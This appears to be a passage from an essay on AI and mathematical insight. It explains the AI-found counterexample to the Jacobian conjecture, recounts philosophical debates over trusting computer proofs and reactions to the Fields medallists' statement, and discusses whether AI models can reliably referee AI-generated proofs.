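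Bessis argues for this requirement from experience. One of his best theorems was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding a language to express it. Those definitions later helped him solve a famous conjecture, and he calls the self who got the credit "a social parasite" of the self who wrote the definitions. He thinks AI could reach "problem-solving supremacy long before it achieves concept-building adequacy".

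But requiring new problems would exclude many of the best human insights. Eugenio Calabi posed a question about curved spaces in the 1950s, and Shing-Tung Yau answered it in the 1970s and later received a Fields Medal. Andrew Wiles proved a theorem that Fermat had stated more than three centuries earlier. Both Yau and Wiles are credited with insight even though someone else had asked the question. Solving problems and building theories are also hard to separate. Bessis quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions but thinks that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought. Mathematicians need problems that show where a concept is missing.

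It therefore makes more sense to treat posing problems and building theories as further achievements than as conditions for any insight. Current evidence is much stronger for AI solving problems than for AI doing either of these. For the benchmark FrontierMath, mathematicians wrote 49 open problems and rated their importance in advance, so that nobody could play down a result afterwards. Yang-Hui He reports that by autumn 2026, AI had solved five alone and five with people. There is no comparable record of problems that AI posed and mathematicians then chose to work on. Yang-Hui He is neutral on whether AI will create new fields, but sees no reason why it couldn't, since solving open problems already takes creativity.

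A machine can easily produce conjectures, so their number is weak evidence of insight. Better evidence would be a definition that an AI introduced for one problem and mathematicians then adopted for others because it made their work easier. Bessis's definitions met this standard even though he never submitted the paper containing them to a journal. Other mathematicians took up the paper's language in a 700-page book.

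## How far can experts understand or trust results they did not derive?

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, was false (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample that anyone could check in a few minutes, but checking it did not show why it worked. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Arno van den Essen, who has studied the problem since 1985, writes that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example, beyond the use of AI.

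### Checking the counterexample

A polynomial map sends each point to a new point by formulas that use only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant at a point is, roughly, the factor by which the map scales a tiny volume there. Where this factor is not zero, the map is invertible nearby, so no two points very close together go to the same point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, the map is invertible everywhere and its inverse is also a polynomial map. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

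Alpöge's map sends a point (x, y, z), whose coordinates are complex numbers, to (u, v, w), where

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Near the origin, products of two or more variables are negligible, so the map is roughly (z, y, 2x). This doubles one direction and swaps two axes, so its determinant is −2. Computer algebra software quickly confirms that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant independent of Lean, the day after the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

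It remains to find two points with the same image. At (0, 0, −1/4), x and y are zero, so u = z = −1/4 and v = w = 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then

u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

v = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,

w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. It also sends a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), there, because changing the signs of x and y leaves u unchanged and reverses the signs of v and w. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, since one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

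### What Tao's explanation adds

Even after this check, the map looks like an accident. Terence Tao describes how unlikely it seems in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted on the blog What's new two days after the announcement. The formulas have degree 7, so their Jacobian determinant could have degree up to 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term (the post gives 1,299), and here they are all zero. Three polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map.

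Tao then rebuilds the map from ordinary multiplication. Take a linear and a quadratic expression in two variables, s and t:

L = as + bt and Q = cs² + dst + et².

The product of a linear polynomial L and a quadratic polynomial Q is a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them could have been L, so three different pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic. Multiplication is therefore not invertible overall. But a small change to the cubic changes its factors only slightly, so anyone who knows which factor was L before the change can still identify it afterwards. This makes multiplication invertible near each pair, as long as L is not also a factor of Q.

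A counterexample also needs the pairs to form an ordinary three-dimensional space. A pair has five coefficients, so Tao imposes two conditions:

a²e − abd + b²c = 1 and ad + bc = 1.

The first ensures that L and Q share no factor. It also fixes their relative scale, since doubling L and halving Q would leave the product unchanged. The second sets one of the cubic's four coefficients to 1, which leaves three free.

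The pairs that meet both conditions form a curved set in five dimensions. Few such sets can be described by polynomials in three free coordinates, but this one can, using x, y and z. The first three coefficients are a = x, b = 1 + xy and c = 1 − (3/2)xy − (1/2)x²z. Solving the two conditions for d and e involves dividing by x and x², but the divisions leave no remainder, so d and e are polynomials too. The expression 1 + xy keeps appearing in Alpöge's formulas because it is the coefficient b. The outputs u, v and w are, apart from factors of 2, the cubic's three free coefficients.

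The three points with the same image turn out to be the three ways of splitting one cubic, s²t − t³/4, which equals t(s − t/2)(s + t/2):

| Point (x, y, z) | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | st + t²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −s − t/2 | −st + t²/2 |

The vanishing coefficients can also be explained. The map is invertible near every point, so its Jacobian determinant is never zero. A polynomial that is never zero on the complex numbers must be constant, so all its coefficients except the constant term vanish.

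One step remains unexplained. Apart from changes of coordinates, the second condition could have fixed any of three kinds of combination of the cubic's coefficients, but only one kind produces ordinary space. Tao confirms this by calculation but has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. In August, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) used a general theorem to show, without coordinates, which choices work.

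The explanation also helped people find more examples. Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) records that Gallagher had an infinite family on 20 July and that Speyer gave a geometric account three days later. Gao uses these to construct maps that send as many points as one likes to a typical point. Van den Essen shows how someone could have found a counterexample with elementary mathematics and no AI. A more limited explanation, in *Jacobian Conjecture* by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, accounts for which products of x, y and z occur in the map but not for their coefficients.

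AI also helped people understand the result. The day after the announcement, Andy Jiang used it to find a geometric interpretation of the map. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot, which also confirmed several calculations.

### From the four-colour theorem to Thurston

Philosophers have argued about computer results that nobody can follow since Appel and Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko wrote that mathematicians find a proof convincing, can survey it from beginning to end, and could in principle formalise it. Nobody could survey Appel and Haken's proof, because the evidence for a central lemma was that a machine had run a program and printed a certain result. Tymoczko concluded that accepting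 the theorem means accepting a kind of experiment as part of mathematics.

Tymoczko saw trusting a computer to verify a proof as an appeal to authority, and he compared it to a story about Martian mathematicians. One of them, a genius called Simon, proves many theorems in the usual way, then begins to announce others, saying that he has verified the proof but it is too long to print. His colleagues come to trust him, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in their proofs. Tymoczko thought that trusting a computer was more reasonable than trusting Simon, because people have independent grounds for thinking that computers are reliable.

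Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it, and doesn't affect whether it is a proof. In his view, computers give people a new way to check proofs but don't change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that mathematics had always relied on experience. For example, someone who does a long calculation by hand has to believe that they copied every figure correctly.

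The replies about certainty have held up well. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four colour theorem that the proof assistant Coq could check, and few people now doubt the theorem. But William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), thought the controversy had never been mainly about certainty. People also wanted to know why the theorem was true. Collas notes that Thurston asks how mathematicians advance human understanding instead of how they prove theorems.

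In the 1970s Thurston proved one result after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in the usual formal style. Within a few years people were leaving the subject, and some advised students to avoid it because they thought he would leave them nothing to prove. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching others how he thought about them, and that field grew.

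Understanding without a complete proof also causes problems. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn used Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces as an example of a great insight that could become an obstacle, because nobody else could build on it safely until someone supplied the details. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish two notions of proof involved in this dispute. A logical proof is one that a machine can check, while an intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp and reuse. The two used to come together, because nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede therefore call OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result an answer but not yet a solution.

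### The Fields medallists' statement and its critics

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced that result, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that language models can solve major open problems, but they object to companies using these problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified, often until a student could learn them from a textbook. Companies announce solutions hastily, without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work. The medallists fear that the mass production of true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground", which is close to what Thurston saw happen to foliations.

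Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding matters in practice because people who lack it often ask the wrong question, so a correct answer doesn't help them much. Cohn thinks current models solve problems much better than they explain the solutions, and that working through their messy arguments is slow, unpleasant and earns mathematicians little credit. If nobody does this work, a discovery is "just words on a page". Cohn's example, from outside AI, is Shinichi Mochizuki's announced proof of the ABC conjecture, which relates addition to prime factors. Other mathematicians have been unable to absorb the proof, so even if it is correct, it has had far less influence than it should.

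More than 7,200 people had signed the statement by 16 September. Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, declined. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve, and recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (1, 7, 19, 37), then the differences between those (6, 12, 18), and noticed that the next row is always 6. That didn't prove the theorem, but it later helped him understand polynomials. He disagrees that understanding is the primary goal. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand things, while others, including Gowers, are closer to the opposite end of the range, and he doesn't want to call either attitude wrong.

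Other critics think mathematicians should look at their own institutions first. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan points out that departments have long judged people by how many papers they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing papers efficiently. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, argues that the profession has not looked after its students and ideas with the "great care" that the statement describes. These criticisms don't refute the medallists' argument, since a goal can be right even if people have served it badly, but they suggest a remedy that mathematicians control. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", comparable to the credit traditionally given for proving an open problem.

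Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who wrote the other response, rejects more of the statement. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that experts have always been selective about what they understand and often use theorems whose proofs they have never studied. Finding one's longitude was once a great scientific problem, and few people regret that a satellite receiver now lets anyone do it without skill. The comparison supports Nguyen's view for users, but engineers still had to understand relativity to correct the satellites' clocks.

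Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, accepts much of the complaint about the companies, and calls OpenAI's October papers "atrociously written" despite some tremendous ideas. But Calegari doesn't think AI is using up mathematics. Solving every problem in the Langlands programme, a vast network of conjectures, would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, similarly argues that human understanding can deepen even as new results depend on it less, but that this understanding could plausibly stall if universities don't adapt.

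The Jacobian counterexample is some evidence for the optimists. It came with no explanation, but within a few weeks several people had explained and generalised it. It was an unusually easy case, though, because the example fits on three lines and the problem was famous enough to attract experts at once. Few of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October will get that much attention.

### Can people learn a machine's ideas?

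Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this with chess grandmasters in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They looked inside it for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach these to the grandmasters.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers took positions where the program's search had preferred one line of play to another, and compared the network's numbers for the two lines. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that met the condition

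v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for every pair, where z⁺ holds the numbers for the preferred line and z⁻ those for the rejected one. Each product is a weighted total. Among all the lists that worked, they chose one with small weights, most of them zero, so that each concept involved only a few of the network's numbers.

Most concepts found in this way would be of no use to a person, so the researchers kept only those that were teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on examples of it, found the right moves in new positions. It counted as new if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

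Four grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles. All four gave answers that matched AlphaZero's more often in the last stage than in the first, though some improved much more than others.

This is good evidence that experts can learn from a machine that nobody designed to teach them. But four people is a very small sample. There was also no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero, which a player could improve by learning to recognise a type of move without being able to say why it is good. Schut and colleagues also describe a case in which the teaching failed.

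The researchers chose concepts that were easy to teach, so the result also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. So some of what makes such a network strong may have no close counterpart in human thinking about chess.

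Mathematicians have an advantage over the grandmasters because a language model writes its argument in words and symbols they already use, so they don't have to extract the idea from the network's internal numbers. When the argument is hard to follow, it is usually because it is long and poorly explained, and both can improve.

### Trust without understanding

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or vouched for every part of it. Hardwig argued that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think somebody else has it. Otherwise, we would have to say that no one knows the result of that experiment.

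Computers complicate this, because the chain of trust may not end with a person. In 2009 Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that is relevant to justifying its result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for that person to know all of this. A simulation with billions of steps is essentially opaque to everyone, including its programmers.

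Juan Durán and Nico Formanek replied in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that gives the right result most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. They list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable: verification and validation, robustness when the method or assumptions change, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. Their theory was about computer simulations, but it can also apply to AI.

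The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not fit Hardwig's account well. Even Alpöge has not mastered all of it, so those who trust Alpöge are not relying on someone who has all the reasons. Experts can instead vouch for the checking. On Durán and Formanek's view, that is enough, because the independent kernels and Lean's long record are evidence of a reliable process. Few results in science have such strong support, though the checking does not explain why the hypothesis is true.

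An AI-written proof that nobody has formalised is harder to assess because AI proofs vary so much in reliability. Few of OpenAI's October manuscripts needed quick correction, but most of Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems did not hold up. OpenAI had chosen what to publish, while nobody had yet sorted Aletheia's answers, so neither record shows how likely a particular new proof is to be correct. The Leiden Declaration warns, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), that wrong AI proofs can look plausible and be hard for people to check. For an unformalised proof, Hardwig's older kind of trust works better. Most people can believe the disproof of the unit distance conjecture because nine mathematicians studied the argument and explained it.

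A neural network that controls a plasma is opaque in a different way from a long proof. A person can check any single step of either, but while a proof's theorem follows if every step is valid, a network can perform every multiplication correctly and still produce the wrong command. Operators therefore have to rely on the controller's past performance, which, unlike a valid proof, covers only the conditions in which they have tried it. The tearing controller on DIII-D, for example, failed in one shot when it reached a power limit that its training had not included.

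However, operators can limit the damage from a bad command in ways that aren't available to mathematicians facing a false lemma. PACMAN, for example, checks commands before sending them to the machine. With such safeguards, an operator can reasonably test a controller before believing it is reliable.

### Can AI referee AI?

If people can't read everything that AI produces, AI might check it for them. The Jacobian counterexample provided a simple test of this. In July 2026 a blogger gave Alpöge's map to 14 language models from different developers, none of which could search the web, and described it as something the user might have discovered. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, confirmed that it was a counterexample. Five rejected it, wrongly stating that the determinant was not constant. One ran out of space before answering, and Claude Opus 4.8 asked for more information.

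These models had learned from texts in which the conjecture was still open, which may have made them more doubtful. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, two days after the announcement, what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found. Telling a model that the conjecture is false can help. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports telling ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asking whether a related conjecture might also have a small counterexample. ChatGPT produced one in four variables. Claude Fable 5 then checked the algebra independently and found a smaller one in three variables. The author took responsibility for the whole paper.

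The blogger's test is too small to rank the models, and it included no false counterexamples, so a model that accepts every claim would have passed. A controlled version would mix the real map with near-copies that fail. For example, changing 2x to 3x in the formula for w leaves the map looking just as plausible, but its determinant becomes 3x²z − 3 wherever y = 0, which is not constant. A good referee would accept the original and reject the copies in repeated runs, whether or not the prompt called the conjecture open.

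Even a fairly accurate referee can accept more wrong proofs than correct ones when most of the proofs it checks are wrong. Suppose a model accepts 95 per cent of correct proofs and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and it checks 200 proofs of which 13 are correct, as in Aletheia's case. It will accept about 12 correct proofs and 37 wrong ones, so about a quarter of the proofs it accepts are correct. If three such models made mistakes independently and all three had to accept a proof, about 88 per cent of the accepted proofs would be correct. But if all three accepted the same wrong proofs, the figure would still be about a quarter.

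In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument, then reading it critically. Idrissi doesn't treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent, but finds that their objections often save time. An objection is more useful than an approval because it points to a particular step, which a person can then check. For example, the five models that rejected Alpöge's map made a specific claim about its determinant, which anyone with computer algebra software could have disproved in seconds.
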